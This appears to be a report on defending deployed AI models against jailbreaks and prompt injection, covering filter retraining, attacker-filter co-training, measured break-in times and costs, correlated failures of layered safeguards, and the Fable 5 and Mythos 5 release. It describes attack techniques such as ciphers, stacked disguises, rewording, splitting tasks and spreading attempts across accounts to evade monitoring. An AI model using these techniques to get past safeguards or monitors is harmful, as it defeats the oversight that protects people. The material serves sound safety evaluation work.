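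Engineers then reproduce the attack and work out which part of it matters. A language model writes variants that use the same technique for other harmful goals. The engineers add harmless examples, retrain the filter, set its threshold, and check that it doesn't block more honest users than before. They also need to check that it still stops older attacks. For this reason, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, against jailbreaks from earlier rounds.

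A company that can't wait for all this can block more than it would like in the meantime. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes cybersecurity safeguards that block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI admits that the new safeguards obstruct some honest users and plans to reduce this over time.

The last step is to put the new filter into every product and attack it again. Anthropic did this with Fable 5's filter in June 2026. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, The Decoder reports that the UK institute's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from testing the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*,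 so the institute couldn't confirm whether the updates worked.

### A simple model of exposure

A rough measure of a system's exposure is the average number of attack techniques that work against it at any moment. This equals the number of new working techniques attackers find each month, multiplied by the average number of days each one keeps working, divided by 30.

Suppose attackers find 4 techniques a month. The company takes 10 days to notice each one, 3 to retrain and test the filter, and 2 to deploy it, so each technique works for 15 days. On average, 2 techniques work at any given time. If new techniques appear at random, the chance that at least one works on a given day is 1 − e^−2, or about 86%. The table changes one part of this invented case at a time.

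| Case | New techniques per month | Days open | Average number open | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 15 | 2.0 | 86% |
| Retraining takes 1 day instead of 3 | 4 | 13 | 1.7 | 82% |
| Noticing takes 2 days instead of 10 | 4 | 7 | 0.9 | 61% |
| Noticing takes 2 days, but attackers automate | 20 | 7 | 4.7 | 99% |

Faster retraining helps little because most of the delay comes before retraining starts. A company that halves its response time still falls behind if attackers find new techniques five times as fast.

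Poor repairs also add to exposure. If each repair has a 50% chance of leaving a variant that still works, every original technique leads to an average of two holes, one after the other, and exposure doubles. The model gives every technique equal weight, although some are more harmful than others. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons that works for a day could matter more than a trick for writing insults that works for a year.

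### Learning from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a filter can learn to stop variants of known jailbreaks. They used six kinds of jailbreak, including ciphers, gradual escalation and automated rewriting, and gave the defenders one successful example of each. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of each kind, aimed at different harmful goals. The researchers retrained Llama Guard 2, an early filter from Meta, on these imitations and a set of harmless requests.

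Averaged over three guarded models, retraining cut the success rate by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% for variants the filter hadn't seen. For example, the researchers trained the filter on requests in ASCII code or a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, then tested it on requests in Morse code. When they retrained the filter on the original examples alone, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time across both groups of attacks, compared with 1.3% when they used all the imitations.

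Fixed text patterns written to match the examples also cut the success of the same attacks more than fifteenfold, but they did much worse on the variants. A company in a hurry can use such patterns as a stopgap.

Retraining raised refusals of ordinary requests only slightly, partly because the researchers reset the threshold to keep the original refusal rate. But the harmless training examples and test requests both came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this probably helped keep the increase small. The test also provides little evidence about harmless requests that resemble the attacks, such as a puzzle written in a cipher.

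The experiment begins after the company has found an attack, so it doesn't measure how long the company takes to find one, which was the delay that mattered most in the invented example. It also ends before anybody attacks the retrained filter. The researchers chose the variants themselves, and they warn that attackers who knew how the repairs worked might design attacks to evade them.

Even rapid repair comes too late if one harmful answer can do serious damage. Peng and colleagues think it suits misuse that takes a long series of exchanges, because the company may notice partway through. The company may also get an early warning if people try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as making the model swear, before using it for anything dangerous.

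### Training the attacker and the filter together

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole loop of attacking a filter and retraining it. Its attacking program keeps a pool of disguises for harmful requests. The program collects new disguises from public sources, combines and mutates old ones, and keeps those that work on a small test model. It uses each failed attack to choose another disguise, and can stack up to three. The pool grew from 50 disguises to 200 while the filter trained against it.

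The filter started as Qwen3Guard-8B and was trained for 20 rounds on 500 examples each. The attacker disguised half of the examples, and 90% of all examples were harmless. Disguising harmless requests teaches the filter that an odd format isn't itself a sign of harm. The finished filter allowed 80% of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench, compared with 59% for a version trained without disguised harmless examples.

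On nine public benchmarks, the finished filter had an average recall of 95.0%, compared with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard and 89.0% for YuFeng-XGuard, the best rival. Qi and colleagues also trained a version on a fixed set of attacks from the fully developed attacker, and it reached 89.6%. So about half of the improvement over Qwen3Guard came from ordinary retraining, and the rest from continuing to adapt the attacker and the filter to each other.

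The benchmarks are fixed test sets, and results in the same paper show their limits. Qwen3Guard caught 98.2% of the harmful requests in one of them, HarmBench. When DARWIN's attacker disguised those requests, it got 99.7% of them past Qwen3Guard, in fewer than three tries on average.

Qi and colleagues tested their filter on kinds of attack that it hadn't trained on. They took 30 disguises that worked differently from those in training and applied them to 100 new harmful requests. An early version of the filter missed 54% of the resulting prompts and a late version missed 26%, so training against one set of disguises helped with others. A persistent attacker would probably get more past the late version, because the test prompts weren't adapted in response to it.

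The paper does not test the finished filter against an adaptive attacker from outside the training loop. Such a test would be useful because a defence trained against one evolving attacker can fail against another. DARWIN's attacker succeeded on 92% to 100% of goals against the four defenders it tried from LSA and MAGIC, two earlier projects that also trained attackers and defenders together. Those defenders, however, were chat models without a separate filter.

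The filter also becomes outdated quickly if training stops. Qi and colleagues saved copies of the attacker and the filter during training. An attacker with 150 disguises got 84% of HarmBench's goals past the filter saved when there were only 50.

### What an account's history adds

Several blocks on one account can be strong evidence of an attack, which a filter misses if it judges each request alone. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests and has a recall of 95%. If false alarms are independent, only about one in 6,500 honest customers who each send 200 requests will be blocked three or more times. An attacker who makes 20 attempts will be blocked about 19 times.

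In practice, false alarms aren't independent. A virologist or a security tester may trigger the filter every day.

An account's history can also reveal a task that someone has split into harmless-looking pieces, as Trajectory Labs' testers did against Fable 5.1. It also helps the company repair its filter. If the filter blocks 30 similar requests and the next one gets a long answer, the company should look at that answer, because the attacker may have just found a working technique. This monitoring could cut the time a company takes to notice an attack from weeks to hours.

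OpenAI says automated systems around GPT-5.6 look across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single moment would make clear. For its successor, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI improved how its safeguards use context from several conversations, and it treats accounts it considers higher-risk more conservatively. It also trained the model itself to refuse more kinds of ambiguous requests from these users. This is a sensible way to use weak evidence, since a wrongly suspected customer loses some help but keeps the account.

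Attackers can respond by spreading out their attempts. Someone who makes 20 attempts from 20 accounts leaves at most one block in each, so a rule triggered by three blocks in one account never applies. The company then has to link the accounts, for example through payment details, network addresses or similar wording, though a rewording attack makes wording harder to match. An attacker can also wait days between attempts, hide among the customers of a business that resells access, or practise on another company's model. All of this takes time and money, but a criminal group that already trades in stolen accounts will find it easier than a lone amateur.

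### The UK institute's record

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, has the best-known evidence that breaking into AI systems is getting harder. The institute's testers look for universal jailbreaks that get answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. In biological misuse tests of two leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier one and over 7 hours to break the later one, about 40 times as long.

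The UK government described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations, but the comparison rests on only two systems and one successful attack on each. The two times also measure somewhat different things, because testers broke the earlier system with a public attack they already knew about but had to invent a new one for the later system. Much of the increase may therefore come from blocking a known attack, which is real progress but a gain that a company can make only once.

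The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but it also found that progress was very uneven. Davies (2025), speaking for the institute's red team in *State of Jailbreaks*, said that one model took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Recent models from different companies took from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models whose weights anyone can download were much easier to break, and no developer can repair a copy already on someone else's computer.

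More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on a test of hard science questions with how well they held up in a public contest to attack AI agents. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the gains in robustness mainly to companies' spending on defences, such as separate classifiers. So the next model won't be safer just because it is smarter, and safeguards can weaken if a company neglects them.

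Davies called break-in time "a pretty rough metric". The testers get better too, and he said they had answered each advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks. If the same people had attacked both systems with the same skill and tools, the gap might have been wider than 40-fold. But an outsider can't separate the effect of stronger defences from that of better testers unless the institute also runs its newest attacks on old systems.

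Results from 2026 don't show a further rise in break-in times. The jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took six hours. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. These attacks worked over long tasks and seemed to leave the model's hacking skills intact. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the ones reported before launch, but the institute expected more testing to reveal similar jailbreaks.

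These times aren't directly comparable with the 7 hours from 2025, because that test concerned biology, where filters can be stricter. Six hours in cybersecurity could even be an improvement on the 10 minutes that Davies gave for less protected subjects. Still, experts broke into two of the most heavily defended models of 2026, each in little more than a working day at most.

OpenAI has since worked on the model's own refusals. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. This is a large gain against the tested attacks, but it doesn't show how long an expert would need to find a new attack.

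### Measuring effort when software does the attacking

Expert hours are a good measure of an attacker's costs only if the attacker needs an expert. Suppose breaking last year's filter took a specialist 7 hours at $200 an hour, or $1,400, and breaking this year's takes 70 hours, or $14,000. If an automated attacker can now break the new filter with $500 of computing, the cheapest attack costs about 64% less than last year's, even though the human hours required have risen tenfold. Anthropic's automated red teaming took less than two days to beat the best entries from months of bounties, which suggests that this scenario is now plausible.

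FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, therefore measures break-in costs in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a toolkit that automatically takes known jailbreaks apart and recombines the pieces. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models and counted a technique as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. A technique that worked on Grok 4.5 in every area tested cost $58 to find, and one for cybersecurity alone cost $24. The toolkit broke Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

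The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains why dividing total spending by the number of jailbreaks found can give a misleading estimate of what a jailbreak costs. If a $10,000 search finds 100 jailbreaks, the average cost is $100, but if all 100 are slight variations on one trick, an attacker may have to spend far more than $100 to find it. Grading errors also affect the estimate. In a check on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, the automated grader missed 21 of the 85 that people had labelled as successful attacks, so that model may be even easier to break than its estimated cost suggests.

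The $14,000 figure applies to an attacker who only recombines known techniques. That cost would stop a casual attacker but not a government or an established criminal group. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. This helps explain why FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the UK institute's experts had found some in every round before launch. OpenAI had also fixed the reported jailbreaks by the time FAR.AI tested the model.

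Defenders can automate their searches too. OpenAI looked for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. It plans to keep searching while the model is in use. In the exposure model, a technique that the company finds and fixes before any attacker finds it is never open. The company can also see its filter's scores and doesn't risk being banned. But an attacker needs only one working technique, so the company has to find nearly all of them.

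Hours and dollars don't measure an attacker's chance of getting caught. A company that watches accounts has many chances to stop a $500 automated attack that sets off 10,000 blocks before it succeeds, but it may never notice a $500 attack that sets off only five. The attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters that the UK institute published in February 2026 set off many blocks. If testers report the number of blocked requests before the first success, along with the cost, readers can tell these cases apart.

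## Why results for the model and the filter do not add up to a result for the system

Many published results describe either a model without its filters or a filter without its model. Multiplying the two failure rates gives a good estimate of the whole product's failure rate only if the filter misses the prompts that fool the model about as often as it misses other prompts.

For a single attempt, the chance of harm is

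P(harm) = P(prompt passes input filter) × P(model complies | prompt passed) × P(answer passes output filter | prompt passed and model complied)

The vertical bar means "given that". The middle term covers only the prompts that the input filter missed, and the last term covers only the harmful answers to those prompts. A model-level evaluation measures compliance on all the attack prompts, including those the filter would have blocked, so its result can't simply replace the middle term.

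### Multiplying two failure rates

Suppose a model complies with 5% of a set of attacks, its input filter misses 5% of the same set, and there is no output filter. If the two failures are independent, 0.25% of the attacks succeed (5% of 5%). If the filter instead misses half of the attacks that the model complies with, 2.5% succeed, ten times as many. The table shows both cases for 10,000 attacks.

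| | Independent failures | Filter misses half of what fools the model |
|---|---|---|
| Filter misses, model complies (harm) | 25 | 250 |
| Filter misses, model refuses | 475 | 250 |
| Filter blocks, model would have complied | 475 | 250 |
| Filter blocks, model would have refused | 9,025 | 9,250 |

In both cases, the model complies with 5% of prompts when tested without the filter, and the filter has 95% recall. But of the 500 prompts that get past the filter, the model complies with 5% in one case and 50% in the other. The two separate results show only that the system's attack success rate is between 0% and 5%.

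Repeated attempts make the difference more serious. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 22% chance of at least one success at the lower rate and a 92% chance at the higher one.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for two safeguards that receive the same prompt:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between the failures, which is 0 if they are independent. If a model and a filter each fail on 5% of attacks, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the rate at which attacks get past both from 0.25% to about 0.7%. In the 2.5% case, the correlation is about 0.47.

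### How often safeguards fail together

The filter and the model can fail on the same prompt when a disguise hides the request's purpose from both. Joint failures can also be rarer than if the two failed independently because, as Xin and colleagues found, many jailbreaks manipulate the model with text that a filter easily recognises.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint failures among filters that check each action an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that the filters should have stopped. If their failures had been independent, both would have missed about 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. Each judge therefore missed about half of the actions that the other missed, much as in the worse of the two invented cases.

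A judge combined with a set of 174 text-matching rules did much better. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions and the judge alone missed 10.5%, but together they missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% given by multiplying the two rates. The rules use no language model, which may explain why their mistakes overlapped less with the judge's. But Yang could not establish how much of the overlap between judges was due to actions that any judge would find hard to recognise. Estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

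Improving one filter also doesn't necessarily improve the system. Yang added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule set's own miss rate by about 20%. But the judges between them were already stopping every harmful action that the extra rules caught, so the system didn't stop any more harmful actions than before.

No attacker adapted to the filters in these tests, and some of the test data had been used in developing the rules. The rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a separate collection covering subjects they did not target. An attacker who knew the rules could write actions that matched none of them, so the near-independence may not hold under a deliberate attack.

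*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares filters with a model. GuardrailAgent is a filtering system that checks prompts against stored jailbreaks and written descriptions of attack techniques, then checks the model's answers against stored harmful answers. The researchers tested it and two other filters on jailbreaks aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model chosen because its own protections were weak. The table gives the share of prompts that each input filter missed.

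| Input filter | All jailbreak prompts | Prompts that fooled the model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 60.5% | 56.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 32.4% | 40.8% |
| GuardrailAgent | 6.9% | 13.7% |

GuardrailAgent's miss rate was twice as high on the prompts the model complied with as on the whole set. Multiplying its overall miss rate by the model's compliance rate would therefore predict half as many successful attacks as actually got past the input filter. The same calculation would slightly overestimate them for OpenAI's filter, so readers have no standard correction to apply to an unfamiliar filter.

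An output filter has to catch the attacks that have already passed the input filter and fooled the model. Among the prompts that did both in each system, GuardrailAgent's output filter caught 15.9%, Llama Guard 4 caught 13.7%, and OpenAI Moderation caught 3.1%. AutoDefense, which checks only answers, caught 47.3%, but that is out of all the prompts that fooled the model, including those an input filter would have blocked. An output filter's recall on a general collection of harmful answers may be a poor predictor of its recall on the answers it actually receives.

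### A measured chain

In another experiment, Chang and colleagues reworded the 1,440 jailbreak prompts and counted how many passed each stage. The table lists the two checks in GuardrailAgent's input filter separately.

| Stage | Prompts remaining | Share of those that reached the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompts | 1,440 | |
| Passed the comparison with stored jailbreaks | 232 | 16.1% |
| Also passed the check against known techniques | 48 | 20.7% |
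| Got the model to comply | 20 | 41.7% |

Multiplying the three shares gives the correct overall rate, 1.4%, because each share is calculated only from the prompts that got past the previous stage. If the three stages had been tested separately on all 1,440 prompts, the product might have been wrong.

The 1.4% figure comes from a weak attack. A language model replaced words with synonyms for up to 20 rounds, stopping once the prompt no longer resembled a stored jailbreak closely enough to be flagged. The attack was not designed to get past the other check or to keep the prompt effective against the target model. The original prompts did better, with 6.9% passing the whole input filter and 4.9% succeeding. Of the prompts that passed the filter, about 71% of the originals worked, compared with 42% of the reworded ones.

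Chang and colleagues suggest that the rewording may have removed some of what made the jailbreaks effective. An attacker could have sent the originals, so 4.9% is a better guide to the system's weakness, but it still doesn't cover an attacker who adapts to every stage. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) found that standard attacks against one layered defence succeeded on 0% of a set of very dangerous requests, while an attack designed for layered defences succeeded on 71%.

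### Testing the parts separately

Adaptive attackers create a further problem for anyone trying to combine results. An attacker who adapts to one filter will end up with different prompts from an attacker who adapts to another, so the two tests no longer use the same inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that researchers often confuse:

- Can an attacker who adapts to each safeguard separately reach the same harmful goals past both?
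- Do both safeguards fail when they receive the same prompt?
- How often does an attacker succeed against the complete system?

Calculating how often a jailbreak gets past both the filter and the model requires results for both on the same prompts. A company deploying the system needs to know how often the complete system fails, and separate tests of the model and the filter don't measure that.

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared these results for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old open model, using 100 harmful goals and an automated attacker that knew which defences it faced. The strongest safeguard, a guard classifier, blocked so much that it would have hidden any effect of combining the others, so they also tested a system of the remaining six. The attacker beat all six on 47% of goals when it attacked each one separately, but succeeded on 57% when it attacked them together. The estimate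 from separate tests therefore made the system look safer than it was.

The same thing happened with all four pairs of safeguards tested. One pair consisted of two simple text filters, which together would have blocked at most 7 of 800 attack prompts. In separate tests, the attacker beat one filter on 72% of goals and the other on 74%, about the same as with no defence. It succeeded on 72% against the two combined. The separate results might suggest that the combination offered some protection, because the attacker beat both filters on only 65% of goals in those tests.

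The apparent protection probably came from chance. The attacking program makes random choices, so two runs against the same undefended model succeed on somewhat different sets of goals. Counting only the goals reached in both runs gives a lower success rate even if neither filter does anything.

In the seven-part system, the guard classifier alone cut attack success from 74% to 3%, and adding the other six parts made no measurable difference. But a different automated attacker with a thirtieth of the search budget succeeded on 19% of goals against the same classifier, so the classifier's measured strength depended heavily on the attack.

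The separate tests also underestimated how often the system would refuse honest users. When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused at least once. The complete system refused 83, including 23 that were not refused in any of the separate tests. Two of the safeguards change the text or instructions that the model receives, so they can cause new refusals when combined. The complete system refused 398 of the 400 harmless prompts in another set.

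We can infer little from those exact rates about current commercial systems, which use newer models and different filters. But the experiment shows that estimates of a system's security and usefulness can both be wrong when they are calculated from separate tests of the model and the filter, even if each test is sound.

### Who gets credit for a refusal

A filter often blocks requests that the model would have refused anyway. In the invented example, the filter blocks 9,500 of 10,000 attacks whether or not failures are correlated. If failures are independent, 475 of those blocks prevent a harmful answer, compared with 250 in the correlated case. A company could truthfully say that its filter blocked 95% of attacks in either case, though the filter prevented nearly twice as many harmful answers in the first.

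*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counted refusals by a filter separately from refusals by the model behind it. The researchers placed WildGuard, a text-only filter, in front of two open models that read text and images. Each test used 100 harmful requests. The filter replaced any blocked answer with a fixed message, so the researchers could count its blocks exactly and then use a language model to identify the tested model's own refusals.

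The filter's share of all refusals changed completely depending on what it had read:

| What the filter read | Blocked by the filter | Refused by the model | Filter's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text, with the harmful request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request that the attacker sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

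The 0% result reflects a weakness that an attacker could exploit, because the filter could not read images and so never received the harmful request. In the 41% to 45% case, the filter read what a real filter would receive, and the model still produced more of the refusals than the filter did.

The 99% result could not happen in a deployed product. The test software gave the filter the original harmful request from the benchmark instead of the disguised version the attacker sent to the model. This lowered the measured attack success rate from between 25% and 48% to 1%. Zhang and colleagues traced the mistake to the software having only one place to store the prompt, so it could not distinguish the original request from the disguised version. They found the same limitation in four other published test programs.

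A filter's share of refusals doesn't measure how much harm it prevents, because the filter may block requests that the model would have refused anyway. The model never answers a blocked request, so a tester has to run the model without the filter to find out whether it would have refused.

Crediting a filter for a model's refusals becomes a problem when a company uses the filter with another model. In one of the image tests, a model behind a text-only filter refused 91 of 100 requests, but the filter blocked none of them. A company that credited the filter with those refusals might expect it to protect Pixtral-12B as well. Pixtral gave harmful answers to 60% of the image requests without a filter, 59% with one text-only filter, and 61% with another. A filter that could read images cut the rate to 2%.

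This way of counting could also help explain the empty replies in Franco's tests of Claude. Anthropic's API labels filter refusals, so a tester who recorded those labels could probably tell many filter refusals from the model's own.

### When a model's good result does not carry over

A model may resist nearly every attack in a model-level evaluation and still give harmful help in a product. The evaluation doesn't measure how well the filters would catch an attack that fools the model. If the product sends blocked requests to a fallback model, the user may get an answer from a model that the evaluation didn't cover.

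Protections can differ between products built on the same model. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, like Fable 5.1, handled harmful requests better with the chat site's system prompt than without one, so a business that builds its own application can't assume it will get the same results.

The task can matter even more, particularly if the model reads material from outside sources. A tester who types harmful requests into a chat window learns little about how the model responds to instructions hidden in a web page or a tool's output. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card, reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. When the same model controlled a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate rose to 78.6%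 without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Longer conversations can also change which model looks safer. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the new model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor in conversations with several turns. A model could also compare well on single requests and poorly in longer conversations, because attacks such as Crescendo need several turns to work. A test that starts a new conversation for every prompt can't detect that weakness.

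Results for a complete system become outdated when the company changes a filter, even if the model stays the same. The change may make the system more secure or less so, and a reader can't tell from the model's name alone which result applies.

### When a safe system contains an unsafe model

A low attack success rate for a complete system can also hide a weak model. The image-reading filter cut Pixtral's harmful answers from 60% to 2%, but the model itself was no safer. Anyone who downloaded Pixtral and ran it without the filter would still get the 60% rate.

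Commercial models can show a similar gap. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, reports that when the model used extended reasoning, prompt injections in a web browser succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The 0.5% figure applies to someone using the protected browser product, but the 31.5% figure is more relevant to a developer who gives the same model a browser without those safeguards.

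Two models that perform similarly on their own can also form systems that perform very differently. Without safeguards, the model underlying Fable 5 did slightly better against browser injections than Opus 4.8. With the safeguards Anthropic had deployed at the time, Fable 5's failure rate was 6.5%, 13 times the rate for Opus 4.8 with its safeguards. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large for models that performed almost equally without safeguards.

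How the model behaves on its own matters whenever somebody uses it without the filters, because a good result for the whole system then gives no assurance. A company may deliberately remove some filters for vetted customers, as Anthropic does with the Mythos models, or leave them off by mistake, as it did with its contractors' exchanges. An attacker who steals the model's weights can run it without any filters.

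System results can also hide changes over time. Suppose a company's old model complies with 5% of a set of attacks, and its filter misses 20% of the attacks that work on the model. The new model complies with 20% of the set, but the company also installs a stricter filter that misses only 5% of the attacks that work on the new model. Attacks on the complete system succeed 1% of the time in both versions. Customers using the complete product may see no difference, but customers whose access bypasses the filter now have a model that complies with four times as many of these attacks.

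### Running the same attack with filters off and on

The best way to measure what filters add is to run the same adaptive attacker twice, once with the filters and once without them. Both runs should use the same model version, harmful goals and budget. The attacker must be able to change its prompts in response to the filters, because otherwise the test measures only whether the filters stop attacks designed for the unprotected model.

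A browser test by Anthropic comes close to this design. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, with the following attack success rates per attempt:

| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

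The old safeguards reduced successful attacks by 5% to 22%, while the improved ones reduced them by 80% to 86%. Each figure comes from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so the small improvement for Opus 4.5 with the old safeguards could easily be due to chance. The table shows separately how much Anthropic gained by improving the model and by improving the safeguards, which a single figure for each finished product could not show.

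According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 reports a robustness score against known prompt injections in one setting, connectors to outside services. Readers can't tell from this score how an adaptive attacker would do in a browser, or compare it directly with Anthropic's figures.

A tester should also send the filter the exact prompts that fooled the unprotected model. This is an easy way to measure correlated failure. In the invented example, a filter would miss about 10 of 200 such prompts if its failures were independent of the model's, and about 100 if it missed half of what fools the model. But the PIGuard results from Nasr and colleagues showed that this test can't replace a fresh adaptive attack.

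A company can also send blocked requests to a private, unfiltered copy of the model and check whether it would have complied. It can then fill in all four rows of the earlier table and calculate how many harmful answers the filter prevented. Outside testers usually can't do this because they have no access to the model without its filters. Both runs should also include harmless requests.

Testers need to repeat the runs, because chance affects both the attacks and the grading. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack against an undefended model more than once, the results correlated at only 0.62 on average. Their automated grader also gave a different verdict in 4.7% of repeat gradings of the same answer. A small difference between one run with filters and one run without them is therefore weak evidence that the filters helped.

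Recording the model version can change the result. For one of Yang's judges, the service supplied a different Claude model from the one requested in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was the model name recorded with each response. The discovery overturned one of the rules Yang had set in advance for the analysis. For a complete product, testers also need to record the filter version, because a company may update its filters without renaming the model.

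The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a broader process in five steps. A company should:

1. State what its safeguards must prevent, which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers from getting access and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, preferably with help from outside testers.
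4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Explain why the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

The number of attempts in a test should depend on the attackers it is meant to represent. Ten attempts may be enough to represent a casual user, but not an organised group with automated tools. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that researchers should prioritise testing against clear product safety specifications.

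The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* allows evidence from tests of individual safeguards as well as from tests of the whole system. It acknowledges that evaluating everything at once is often difficult, and suggests testing components separately and combining the results to estimate how much the safeguards would slow attackers down.

That is a reasonable compromise if each component is tested on the attacks that got past the earlier ones. A company might give one team direct access to the model, collect the prompts that work, and ask another team to adapt them to get past the input filter. It could then test the output filter on the model's answers to the prompts that pass. The company should still let some attackers work on the complete product, because Alotaibi and Ahmed found that separate tests underestimated attack success.

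A useful report might show that an attacker with 200 attempts per goal reached 40 of 100 harmful goals with the filters off and 6 with them on, while the filters raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 2%. It would also name the model and filter versions, the product and the date. Readers could then judge the protected product and the unprotected model separately, and another tester could repeat the comparison after an update.

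## One model released with and without filters: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one set of model weights as two products. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with new filters for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Requests that triggered a filter went to Claude Opus 4.8. At launch, Anthropic reported that filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to both models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

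Mythos 5 is the model with only some filters removed, and which ones depends on the user group. Glasswing partners got it with the cybersecurity filters lifted, and Anthropic planned a separate programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cybersecurity ones.

At first, Anthropic did not tell users when its filter for AI development was triggered. Anthropic's explanation, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, was that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can target requests more narrowly, so Anthropic could release it sooner with few false alarms. Within days, the company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and made the fallback visible.

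### Which tests used which form

For the system card, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with safeguards off to find out what the model could do, and Fable 5 with safeguards on to find out what the public would get. It ran some tests on both. When it sent single harmful requests without a system prompt, Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 96.94% and Mythos 5 to 97.09%, a difference within the margin of error. The requests covered 16 policy areas, and the new filters guard only a few of them, so Fable 5 is no safer than Mythos 5 on most subjects.

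In cybersecurity the difference is large. The table compares the unfiltered model with Opus 4.8, the model that answers when Fable 5's filters trigger.

| Test | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Stages of an attack completed against Chrome's JavaScript engine (ExploitBench) | 78% | 40% |
| Attempts that produced a working exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine | 88.4% | 8.8% |
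| Open-source targets where the model gained the ability to write to memory, or better (OSS-Fuzz) | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Known flaws reproduced from a description (CyberGym) | 83.8% | 78.1% |

Opus 4.8 was nearly as good at reproducing known flaws, but Mythos 5 built working Firefox exploits ten times as often.

Anthropic published no separate scores for Fable 5 in the card's cybersecurity tests. Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench runs, after an average of 27 of a possible 300 turns, and similar blocks occurred throughout the other tests. Anthropic therefore concluded that Fable 5 would score almost the same as Opus 4.8. Fable 5 made no progress in another set of tests, in which fallback was turned off so that blocked requests got no answer.

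Nobody tried to evade the filters in these tests. Fable 5 performs like Opus 4.8 for people who state plainly what they want, but anyone who gets past the filters is using the same model that Mythos 5's partners use.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also has companies' cybersecurity filters turned off when it measures what models can do. After one such test raised concerns about autonomy and deception on the real internet, the institute pointed out that the public doesn't get models in that configuration.

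### Attacks on the filters before launch

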